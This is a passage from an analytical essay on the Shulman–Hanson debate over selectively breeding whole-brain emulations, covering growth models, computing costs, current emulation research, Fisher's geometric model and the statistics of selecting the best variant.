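In this version of Shulman's model, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but no amount of hardware moves the project from one row to another or turns a slowing process into an accelerating one. If *k* is 0.5, the second gain still takes ten times as long as the first. Shulman is right that keeping to a fixed doubling time would require a different function for each amount of hardware. He is also right that a tenfold speed-up could look like an explosion, since a doubling that used to take a year would take about five weeks.

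He argues that diminishing returns might cancel out each improvement when the hardware base is small, and that feedback would outweigh them when it is large. With a power law, though, returns diminish according to how much the researchers already know, so a bigger project just reaches the hard problems sooner. Hardware could change the outcome if the project bought more of it as its emulations improved. If *h* grew in proportion to *s^0.6*, for example, the exponents would add, and a project with a *k* of 0.5 would have a combined exponent of 1.1, just enough for growth to accelerate.

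Nobody has measured *k* for emulation software, but economists have estimated much the same quantity for AI software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI discuss the results in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using the number of published papers as a measure of research, they got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though the ranges included values below 1. They then allowed for the computing power that experiments use. If computing makes up about two-thirds of research inputs and its supply is fixed, each effective estimate falls to a third of its original value, which puts them all below 1.

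The same problem would be worse for emulated engineers, because they would share computers with their experiments. Ho and Whitfill also point out that some discoveries have to come one after another. The table's right-hand columns are calculated as if 20,000 engineers did ten times the work of 2,000, which is probably too generous.

Hanson's forecast fits a *k* that starts high and then drops. That would rule out an explosion but still leave the project with large gains. If efficiency rose a thousandfold before the gains stopped, hardware that once ran 2,000 engineers would run two million. Copying could therefore reduce the need for selection even if the feedback loop soon ended.

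### Where the computers would come from

Shulman expected a government to give the project a large share of the country's server farms, or to take over a private project under national security laws. A firm that somehow avoided this could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or quietly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers. He thought a government could run many millions of copies at once, since each would cost less than a well-paid worker.

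Recent cost estimates make that number look too high. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that a detailed human emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Renting them would cost $40,000 an hour, while a senior professional costs about $200. The price would have to fall 200-fold before Shulman's scenario could begin. The memo also uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Together, those chips could run 5,000 emulations with today's method, or a million with a method 200 times cheaper.

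### Working only at one's best

In 2010, Shulman suggested starting every short job from an emulation's best saved state. This would also get more work from the same computers, because people's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they do no work while asleep.

Suppose the emulated mathematician sleeps for eight hours a day, works for four at full power and spends the other twelve at half power, which equals ten hours of peak work. A computer that ran only fresh copies from the peak state would get 24 hours of peak work a day, or 2.4 times as much. Selective breeding that raised output by 10% per round would need about nine rounds to match that gain.

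For jobs longer than about an hour, Shulman suggested letting a copy learn the background, saving its state again and starting new copies from that state for each part of the work. This would be awkward for a proof that the mathematician has to hold in mind for weeks. In the growth model, working at peak multiplies *c* by 2.4, so everything happens 2.4 times sooner, but *k* stays the same.

### Whether one project would pull ahead

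Shulman thought the first project with cheap emulations could leave its rivals far behind, because only it could buy research for the cost of running a copy. Hanson disagreed. He expected money to pour into rival projects as soon as anybody announced a working emulation, however expensive. He couldn't imagine many ways of building one, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He also expected information to leak, and thought the first team to build a faithful emulation might not be the first to build a cheap one.

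Hanson also accused Shulman of a basic economic mistake. Even if an emulated engineer costs little to run, a firm that keeps it for its own research gives up whatever it could have earned by renting it out. Shulman replied that renting out emulations could give the design away, so the leader would do better to keep them in-house for a while and improve them. Hanson's point is a good one once emulations are on the market, because rivals can then hire the same engineers, but it is weaker before the first sale, when the leader has the only copies.

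A one-year lead may also be a bigger advantage than Hanson suggests. With a *k* of 1, the project in the table would increase its knowledge by only about 10% in a year on its original hardware, but 2.7-fold with ten times the hardware. With a *k* of 2 and ten times the hardware, it would reach the point where the equation breaks down in one year. So a one-year lead is reassuring only if growth is fairly slow, which is part of what the two men disagreed about.

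### What more copies cannot do

Some problems may need a better mind than von Neumann's, so they might defeat even the workforce Shulman described, equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about AI. Most models of an intelligence explosion count the number of AIs, but even infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would arguably have had little effect on the world.

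How much extra copies help depends on the problem. Suppose an engineer has one chance in a thousand of finding a certain idea in a year's work. If a thousand copies search independently, the chance that at least one finds it that year is 63%. But if the idea is beyond that engineer, a million copies won't find it either. Copies of one person also tend to miss the same things, so a sensible project would scan several people.

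Having more workers would seem to help in making emulations cheaper, if Hanson is right that most of the gains would come from many small improvements. It might not help in working out how to redesign a mind.

Unmodified copies could also make selection unnecessary by building an AI from scratch. In the same exchange, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying a field for a century in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human. He asked whether those copies could really fail to build a superhuman AI in a month, which would give them about 83 million researcher-years. Hanson expected the hard problems of AI to stay very hard, though he allowed that such a rich society might solve them.

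### Which would come first

That exchange assumed that emulations would arrive while AI was still weak. Hanson said his scenario left out other forms of machine intelligence, and the scenario in *The Age of Em* also requires emulations to come before human-level AI. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, thought this premise very shaky. In a 2016 comment on Luke Muehlhauser's website, he argued that once AI began to work, people would notice and pour money and talent into it.

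Ten years later, Hall looks right. Nobody has a faithful emulation of a fly's brain, but by late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. They had also proved famous conjectures in number theory, the job for which the imaginary laboratory scanned its mathematician.

Some sceptics had argued that AI would win for a different reason, which was that early brain data would help engineers build it. Long before anyone scans a whole human brain, researchers will have scanned small pieces of many brains and recorded their activity. Engineers could train artificial neural networks to imitate those recordings, much as they train language models to imitate text. The resulting networks might supply what human-level AI still lacks, years or decades before the first emulation, even though they would not reproduce any particular person. The sceptics said that anyone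 who doubts this has to explain what people would be doing with such expensive data in the meantime.

A defender of emulation answered that evolution had fitted the brain's design to the behaviour of real neurons, so the design might be of little use in a network of artificial ones. But he admitted that training a network to imitate brain activity might get around this problem. The argument matters less now because AI has advanced without depending on brain data, and the 2026 memo estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day.

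### How far emulation has got

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had its complete wiring diagram for nearly four decades. The most advanced model of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic crawling, but its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. It is also not a copy of any individual worm.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of a fruit fly's brain connected to a simulated body. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly, but Eon's own technical account calls the fly a work in progress and a first step. Two weeks after that account came out, Tuthill and his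 colleagues used a worm's wiring to make a fly's body walk, which is a good reason not to infer much from the Eon fly's walking. Futurism reported that Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain next and eventually to work at human scale.

In September 2026, the research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and others released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, covering more than 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) illustrate it in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Programmers soon had it playing Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault looked at the code behind such demonstrations and found that most did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The creator of one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on a single track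 and made little use of what the fly saw.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and no complete map of its brain exists. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that making one would require running twenty electron microscopes for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. People would then have to correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons, which would cost another $7–21 billion.

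The human brain has 86 billion neurons and a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and scientists have mapped roughly one cubic millimetre of it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

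A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a model needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with use. No one has simultaneously recorded every spike from 90% or more of the neurons in any animal's brain. Most models therefore keep their synapses fixed. The 2026 memo calls the rules for how neurons change over hours and days the critical uncertainty, because existing methods for imaging single synapses in detail destroy the tissue, which prevents researchers from looking at the same synapse twice.

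This gap is especially serious for selective breeding. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not take a month-long geometry course. A laboratory also could not make its synapses strengthen faster during learning, because they would not strengthen at all. Emulations that can hold a brief conversation could therefore arrive well before any that are suitable for breeding.

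Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. The memo's author expects AI that can do almost any intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Unless AI progress stalls or emulation gets vastly more money, such AI will almost certainly arrive before a human emulation.

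### Emulations built by AI

AI could shorten the wait for emulation as well. In the Wellcome estimate, correcting the tracing accounts for more than 95% of the cost, and software is already taking over that work. The memo's author expects advanced AI to eliminate almost all of this cost.

The physical work would still take time. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change. The team would want to test the whole procedure on mice first, because scanning destroys the brain and a mistake with a human would be permanent. Scanning one human brain in a year would then take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, or robots to replace them. The memo estimates that the whole process would take six months if everything goes right the first time, and more realistically over a year.

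By then, breeding emulations would have to compete with improving AI directly. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The emulation would also run at most about five times as fast as a human, because its chips would have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At that speed, the month-long course that took 43 minutes in the earlier example would take six days.

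These figures assume detailed models of neurons and the chips of the mid-2020s. By one estimate, matching the brain's cognitive work takes about a thousandth of the computing power that a detailed simulation does, so emulations that need much less computing power may be possible. But cheaper computing would help AI too, and engineers can change an AI's design more easily than a brain's.

Advanced AI might make selection work better. An AI that had worked out how neurons change over days and weeks could suggest which alterations to try, so a laboratory would waste fewer copies on bad ones. But the more the AI understood, the less the process would resemble breeding and the more it would resemble deliberate design, which selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

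Selection would have a clearer purpose if governments halted AI development before it went much further but allowed work on emulations to continue. The memo's author estimates a roughly 1% chance that emulations would help and countries would also agree to such a pause. The pause would have to last until the first emulation was built, because breeding could not begin before then. If building it took a year and the pause had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, the pause would last long enough only about a third of the time.

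## How often a small change to a working brain improves it

Supporters and critics of selective breeding agree that most changes to an emulation would do harm, but neither side has estimated how rare the helpful ones would be. Until someone has a human emulation to experiment on, the best guides are evolutionary theory and the results of altering real brains or artificial neural networks.

### Why the changes should be small

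Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, compared an organism to a microscope that is slightly out of focus. If you turn a knob very slightly, you have almost an even chance of sharpening the image. If you turn it a lot, you will probably overshoot even if you chose the right direction. The chance of improvement falls as the number of knobs grows, because a random adjustment to all of them at once helps only if their combined effect sharpens the image.

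In 1930 Fisher turned this idea into a geometric model. An organism has *n* independent traits, and one combination of them is best. The organism lies at a distance *d* from this best design, and a random change moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. Let *a* be the part of the movement that points straight at the best design. By Pythagoras' theorem,

*(new distance)² = d² − 2da + r²*

so the change helps only if *a* is greater than *r²/2d*. When *n* is large, *a* roughly follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *r/√n*. The chance that a change helps is therefore

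*1 − Φ(r√n/2d)*

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The table applies the formula to an organism with 100 traits. Its last column assumes that experimenters discard every change that fails to help.

| *r√n/2d* | Size of the change | Chance that it helps | Average gain when it helps | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% of *d* | 46% | 0.15% of *d* | 0.07% of *d* |
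| 1 | 20% of *d* | 16% | 1.1% of *d* | 0.17% of *d* |
| 3 | 60% of *d* | 0.1% | 1.7% of *d* | 0.002% of *d* |

Smaller changes are more likely to help, but they help less. Experimenters who try one change at a time make the most progress per attempt when *r√n/2d* is about 0.6. At that value, about 27% of changes help, and the average attempt closes 0.2% of the distance. Halving the distance would take about 340 attempts if the experimenters made their changes smaller as it shrank.

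The number of attempts needed rises in proportion to the number of traits. With 10,000 traits, halving the distance would take about 34,000 attempts, which a laboratory could still manage if it can run thousands of copies at once. So if Fisher's model fits brains, helpful changes need not be rare. But with that many traits, each helpful change would close less than 0.01% of the distance, and a test of ability could easily miss it. Bigger changes would not solve this problem, because they would almost never help. A change of 20% of *d*, which helps 16% of the time with 100 traits, would help about once in 10²³ attempts with 10,000.

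### Where a brain may differ from Fisher's model

How often a small change improves a brain depends largely on how far that brain is from the best design. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* explains that, in Fisher's model, an organism exactly at its optimum can have only neutral or harmful mutations. Real populations are usually slightly short of that optimum because some harmful mutations spread by chance.

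An experiment with bacteria supports the idea that worse starting points leave more room for improvement. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes populations whose founders had faults of varying severity in the machinery that builds proteins. Populations from three kinds of founder acquired 5, 10 and 12 mutations specific to that machinery, while those from three other kinds acquired none. Populations with less fit founders acquired more of these mutations.

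Small changes are less likely to help if a laboratory scans only exceptional people, because their brains already work very well. But an exceptional human brain may be close to the best design for recognising faces and far from the best design for algebraic geometry. Fisher's *d*, which measures distance from the best design, depends on the task, and nobody knows its value for any kind of thinking.

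The model also assumes that there is one best design and that a change has the same effect whatever the organism's other traits. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* lists both assumptions, and neither is likely to hold for a brain. If there are several good designs, there may be more ways to improve, but a lineage could also settle near a mediocre design. A change that speeds up learning might help one mathematician but make another jump to conclusions.

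Fisher's model also simplifies by assuming that every change affects every trait. Jones (2010) described a study of yeast, worms and mice in which most mutations affected only a small fraction of traits. Mutations that affected more traits also tended to affect each one more strongly. A laboratory could confine a change to one region of an emulated brain more strictly than most genes can. In Fisher's model, this would raise the chance of success mainly by making the whole change smaller. The chance would rise further if the laboratory picked a region that was performing far below its best, but finding one would require some of the understanding that selective breeding is supposed to make unnecessary.

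Biologists have also revised Fisher's conclusion that adaptation consists mostly of small steps. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* notes that large helpful mutations may still be important, although complex organisms do adapt more slowly. More complex organisms take larger steps if the best design keeps changing, but smaller steps if it stays fixed. A laboratory that set a new kind of problem every few rounds would change the best design in a similar way, so large changes might be more useful there than Fisher's original model suggests.

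### Surviving a change and gaining from it

A brain's tolerance is how much change it can take and still work, and its improvability is how often a change makes it work better. Suppose that out of 1,000 changes to one emulation, 900 have no effect and the other 100 do harm. The emulation is very tolerant, but a laboratory can't improve it with any of those changes. If 990 changes ruin a second emulation and ten improve it, the second is much less tolerant but much better for breeding, provided that failed copies cost little to make and test.

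The most striking evidence that the brain can tolerate change comes from people who have lost half of theirs. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed up patients an average of 5.4 years after surgery. Mean IQ was in the 70s for patients whose seizures came from Rasmussen syndrome or blood vessel problems, and in the 30s for those whose cortex had developed abnormally. Most of these low scores had also been low before the operation. Of the 53 patients tested both before and after, 34 changed by less than 15 points, 11 declined and eight improved.

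Some people do much better than that. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere*, studied four adults who had all completed high school. The three without a working right hemisphere had a mean IQ of about 94, compared with 99 in a group of healthy people. One of the four had surgery at age 20, so such recovery may not be limited to young children. But the researchers chose these four partly because they were doing well, so their results show only that such recovery is possible.

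Few of the patients improved after surgery. *Pediatric hemispherectomy outcome* (Shurtleff, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) compared 66 patients before and after the operation and found that five improved, 50 were stable and 11 declined. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery* pooled 57 studies of various epilepsy operations, covering 2,593 patients, and found a mean gain of 2.5 IQ points. Patients whose seizures stopped gained 5.6 points on average, while those whose seizures continued gained only 0.2. Surgery seems to produce many of these gains by removing something that was interfering with the rest of the brain, and a healthy mathematician's brain has no such fault to remove.

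A much smaller nervous system allows a more thorough test. In a lobster's pyloric circuit, three groups of neurons fire in turn to control a rhythm in the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell, and used five or six versions of each neuron. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

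Of these circuits, 4,047,375 (20%) produced roughly the right rhythm. When Prinz and colleagues also required 15 features of the rhythm to fall within the range they had recorded in 99 lobsters, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total. The circuits that passed could still be very different internally. All but one of the synapses could have any of the tested strengths, and the remaining one could have a few of them.

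The simulation covered a wide range of possible circuits and did not start from a working one, so the 2.2% is not the chance that a random change leaves a brain working. Marder's laboratory later ran an experiment closer to selective breeding. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) took 100 working models of the same circuit and changed their settings at random by up to 100%. The larger the changes, the fewer models kept the rhythm. In all 100 models, changes to the neurons' own electrical properties disrupted the rhythm more than changes to the synapses between them. If large brains are similar, a laboratory would break fewer copies by altering synapses than by altering neurons.

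Neither study could have found an improvement, because the researchers scored every circuit by whether its rhythm was normal. A circuit that improved a lobster's digestion would have counted as a failure if its rhythm fell outside the normal range. Tolerance of small changes could still help a breeder indirectly, by letting a lineage build up harmless differences that might later be useful.

### Changes that have made brains abler

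Some drugs and genetic changes of the kind Shulman suggested imitating have improved the performance of real brains, and the clearest examples come from mice.

In 1999 Joe Tsien's laboratory at Princeton bred mice with extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps a synapse strengthen when two signals arrive close together. Young animals make more NR2B than adults do. The altered mice were better than ordinary ones at recognising familiar objects, remembering where they had received a shock, and finding a hidden platform in a pool. Two years later, another team found that mice with the same alteration reacted more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation.

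By 2009 researchers had described about thirty strains of mice that learned or remembered better after a change to a single gene. These mice are strong evidence that simple changes can help, since breeding animals for learning ability reshuffles many genes. But we can learn little from them about how often a change helps, because the scientists had usually picked genes they already suspected of affecting memory, and nobody counted the failed attempts. Random changes should succeed less often than changes to genes chosen this way.

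Drug trials give a better guide to the size of the gains in humans. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of three drugs in healthy adults and measured the effects in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test. Methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, improved overall performance by 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved it by 0.12. The researchers found no reliable effect from d-amphetamine, another stimulant. An effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. That may overstate the effect on intelligence, because methylphenidate mostly improved recall, sustained attention and self-control.

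The gains may be smaller still for the sort of person a laboratory would scan. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave forty people similar drugs and asked them to solve hard packing problems, choosing the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. The drugs made people work harder but less effectively. Those who had done better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. A mathematician might react the same way, producing more work with fewer good ideas.

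An experimenter could try thousands of doses on copies of one person and combine the changes that worked. If ten separate changes each added 0.2 standard deviations, the total gain would be equivalent to 30 IQ points. But many known drugs act on the same few chemical systems, so their effects probably would not add up.

The evidence for electrical stimulation is weaker, although proponents of breeding emulations have relied on it. The best-known method passes a weak current through the scalp. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed experiments that gave healthy people a single session and found no reliable effect on any kind of thinking they examined. Other researchers objected to how the review combined the studies, and some later experiments with repeated sessions or different patterns of current reported benefits. A laboratory that started with electrical stimulation might therefore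 spend its first few rounds trying to reproduce an effect that does not exist.

### Why evolution has not already made the improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a 2009 essay on human enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking why a proposed improvement has not already evolved. If nobody can answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer: the trade-offs have changed since the trait evolved, evolution selected for something other than what people want, or evolution could not produce the improvement.

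The most promising changes to an emulation are those whose drawbacks applied only to a biological body. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so our ancestors had to find more food to support any extra brain activity. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a bigger skull is heavier to carry. None of these limits apply to an emulation, so a laboratory could let its neurons fire more often or add connections that would not fit in a real head.

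Other drawbacks would remain in software. A larger emulation needs more computing power, so its owner would have to choose between running one bigger mind and several ordinary ones. A brain that changes its synapses very readily learns quickly but may overwrite what it already knows, which may be one reason why adults make less NR2B than the young. A computer would not remove this trade-off, because it doesn't depend on the body. The lasting pain in Tsien's mice is easier to deal with, because an emulation's keepers could turn off the pain signals.

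A laboratory would also select for different traits than evolution did. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and someone too absorbed in a problem to hear a predator would have left fewer. An emulated mathematician could safely ignore every noise. The laboratory could therefore look for improvements among changes that evolution rejected because they made people worse at surviving or raising children. Few of these changes would make anyone a better mathematician, but natural selection would have removed even those that did.

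Evolution may also have missed an improvement because it lacked the time or because every small step towards it did harm. Lack of time is a good explanation for missed improvements in advanced mathematics, which people have practised for only a few thousand years. Harmful intermediate steps are less encouraging for a breeder, who also works in small steps and could get stuck in the same place. But unlike an evolving population, a template can go through several bad rounds without dying out if its owners are patient.

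A sudden change of circumstances can make larger improvements possible, as it did for influenza. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compares the virus growing with and without oseltamivir, an antiviral drug. In Fisher's terms, the drug moves the best design away from the virus's current one. The estimated advantage of the most helpful mutation was 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it, and the average advantage of helpful mutations rose from 0.016 to 0.026. Moving a mind from a body to a computer might also make larger gains possible. But influenza had more room to improve because it had become worse at surviving, whereas an emulation would be as good at mathematics on its first day as the person was before the scan.

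### Random changes to artificial neural networks

The nearest thing to a large-scale test comes from language models, which are artificial neural networks. Researchers can copy a trained network, change its billions of connection strengths at random and test the results. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that these changes were more likely to improve a score in larger models. The changes that helped most with one task tended to make the network worse at others. Some of the gains were also superficial. On a school mathematics test, combining the answers of the 50 best variants of one model raised the score by fixing the format of the answer to 19% of the questions and the answer itself to 12.3%.

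Success also depended on the task. According to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), random search found improved variants on the same mathematics test in 12 of 18 models, with an average success rate of 20%. It found no improved variants in any model for the three behaviours that only the narrowest range of settings could bring out.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) had already applied a method called evolution strategies to models with billions of connection strengths. In each of many rounds, the experimenters test a few dozen altered copies, then move the original towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, used this method with 30 copies per round to train models on puzzles such as small sudokus. At first, many copies beat the original. Later,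 none or almost none did, as Fisher's model would predict for a network approaching its best, yet the original kept improving.

Fisher's equation helps to explain how. In a network with so many connections, all the random changes are almost the same size, so the penalty, *r²*, is nearly the same for every copy. The copies still differ in *a*, the part of the change that points the right way, so a copy that does less badly than the others probably moved in a better direction. Averaging the 30 changes, weighted by score, keeps much of what is useful and cancels out some of the rest. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to a smaller step, and this worked, but less well.

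A laboratory could borrow this method. Variants of one template start with the same neurons and synapses, so the staff could average the changes they had made to the brain model without having to merge what each copy had learned. An emulation might then improve even if no single variant were better than its template, and the success rate that both sides argue about would matter less than they assume. Keeping only the best copy, as Shulman proposed, would discard most of the information in the test scores.

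No one knows whether averaging would work on a brain. A language model's connections stay fixed during a test, while an emulation's synapses would keep changing as it learned. Computers can also mark thousands of sudokus in minutes, but a fair test of a mathematician might take months of the emulation's time. The researchers started with general-purpose models that had plenty of room to improve at sudoku, whereas a leading number theorist has already spent decades practising the skill the laboratory wants to improve. The theorist's brain may therefore be more like the networks late in training, when almost every random change made them worse.

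## What one round of selection gains and what it costs

Averaging many changes may turn out to be the better method, but Shulman's procedure keeps a single winner, and a short formula gives the expected gain from doing that:

*gain = −m + i·σ·a*

Here *m* is the average harm a change does, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the variants' true abilities. The test accuracy, *a*, is the correlation between a variant's test score and its true ability. Finally, *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *N* scores exceeds the average score, and it depends only on *N*.

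### Where the formula comes from

Suppose we draw *N* numbers at random from a normal distribution and keep the highest. *The power of selection* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that the highest will be about as rare as one in *N*. By this rule, the best of a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.7. The chance that at least one draw reaches the one-in-*N* level is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 63% when *N* is large.

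The average value of the highest draw is slightly above the rule of thumb. It has no exact formula, so *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds it by numerical integration and lists 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The same calculation gives 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million, so testing a thousand times as many variants raises *i* by only 50%. The gains slow because, as *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* explains, each new draw is less likely to be the best so far, and one that is usually beats the old record by less. The chance of a new record falls from about one in ten after ten draws to about one in a thousand after a thousand.

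The gain depends on the test's accuracy, *a*, because a test score is partly luck. If the luck has a standard deviation of *σₑ*, the scores have a standard deviation of √(*σ*² + *σₑ*²), which equals *σ/a*. The winner therefore scores, on average, *i·σ/a* above the average variant. The share of this lead that reflects ability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability, *σ*²/(*σ*² + *σₑ*²), which equals *a*². So the winner's ability is, on average, *i·σ·a* above the average variant's. Since the average variant is *m* below the template, the winner is on average *i·σ·a* − *m* above the template.

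### An example with assumed numbers

Nobody has measured *m* or *σ* for a brain. As an illustration, if changes lowered IQ by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, about one variant in fifteen would be better than the template.

Assume also a test accuracy of 0.5. Even a good IQ test might do no better among variants that differ by only a couple of points. Suppose luck shifts people's scores with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The test would then have an accuracy of 0.97 among the general public, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15, but only 0.5 among the variants.

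The table shows the expected gain in IQ points.

| Variants tested | *i* | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.9 | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −1.46 | −0.23 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.49 | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.24 | 2.83 | 3.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.86 | 5.75 | 6.72 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the laboratory needs about 450 variants to break even. It could avoid the losses in the table by keeping the old template whenever the winner is worse, but it could not tell from the scores when that had happened. The winner of a thousand variants would score about 10 points above the template's true ability but would be only 0.24 points better on average, and in about 45% of rounds it would be worse. With a million variants, the winner would appear to be 16 points better but would really be 1.86 points better. So when the laboratory retests the winner, it has to leave the winning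 score out of the result.

### Better tests or more variants

If a laboratory tests each variant *k* times and averages the scores, the random errors partly cancel. The accuracy rises to

*√[k·a² / (1 + (k − 1)·a²)]*

If *a* is 0.5 for a single test, testing each variant thirteen times raises it to 0.9. Testing a thousand variants this way would gain about 2.8 points, 50% more than testing a million variants once each. The winner would be worse than the template less than 1% of the time. Using the same 13,000 tests on 13,000 different variants would gain only about 0.9 points.

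The laboratory can give each of the thirteen tests to a fresh copy of the variant, so the scores aren't affected by fatigue or practice from earlier tests, as a person's would be.

Testing in stages can save most of the effort. Testing a thousand variants once, then only the best hundred another twelve times, takes 2,200 tests and still gains about 2.65 points. Testing every variant thirteen times would take 13,000.

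Making large numbers of variants would be more useful if rare changes had much larger effects than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose one change in 100,000 raised ability by ten points. A thousand variants would have a 1% chance of including such a change, but a million would include about ten. After one test each, about five of those ten would score more than ten points above the template, along with nearly 600 lucky ordinary variants. Retesting each of these high scorers twelve times would take about 7,000 tests and easily identify the real improvements. A laboratory that expects rare, large gains should therefore test very many variants briefly, then retest the most promising. If good changes have a maximum size, as in Fisher's model, a million variants might be hardly better than a thousand.

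A laboratory might gain more by selecting changes to different parts of the brain separately. *The power of selection* calculates that picking the best of each of 23 chromosomes would gain about 4.8 times as much (the square root of 23) as picking the best complete set. Suppose the changes in the example affect four brain regions equally and their effects add up. Instead of testing a thousand variants with changes in all four regions, the laboratory could test 250 changes to each region and combine the four winners. With thirteen tests per variant, it would gain 5.1 points instead of 2.8. With one test per variant, it would gain only about 0.1 points instead of 0.24, because each region's effect is smaller and harder to distinguish from luck. It is unknown whether effects in different brain regions would add up.

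### What more testing cannot fix

Repeating a test reduces random error but not bias. Some variants might be good at geometry puzzles without being more intelligent overall, and they would do well on all thirteen geometry tests. If this irrelevant talent had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as real ability, selecting on thirteen tests per variant would gain 1.3 points instead of 2.8. Even an unlimited number of tests would raise the gain to only 1.6.

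Using thirteen different kinds of test would help much more. If a variant's irrelevant talent for one kind were unrelated to its talent for the others, the gain would go back up to about 2.7 points. But most tests have something in common, such as a time limit or a preference for questions with one right answer, and selection would favour variants that benefit from it. (Copies might also game a test deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

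The laboratory can measure random error by giving two copies of each variant different versions of the same test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is *a*², so at an accuracy of 0.5 it would be 0.25. Bias is harder to detect because it affects both sets in the same way.

### Why a copy passes on more than a parent does

Animal breeders use a similar formula, called the breeder's equation:

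*R = h²·S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, and *R* is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the differences between animals that comes from genes whose effects add up. If the chosen cows and bulls are worth ten litres of milk a day more than average and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should average three litres more. Replacing *h*² with *a*² and *S* with the winner's lead, *i·σ/a*, gives the formula for emulations, before subtracting the average harm.

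The equations differ in what is lost between generations. If heritability were 0.5 and nothing else about the family mattered, two parents with IQs of 130 would have children with an average IQ of 115. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, which breaks up combinations that worked well together. The children also do not inherit their parents' education, or any good luck in how their parents' brains grew. A clone would keep the gene combinations but would still have to grow up, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* points out that clones of exceptional people would therefore fall back towards the average.

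A copied emulation keeps all of these advantages. It loses only the part of the winner's lead that came from luck on the test.

An emulation also needs no mate, so a laboratory can base the whole next round on the single best variant. Animal breeders have to choose at least two parents, and usually many more to avoid inbreeding, which makes the parents' average lower than the best animal's score.

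### How long a round takes

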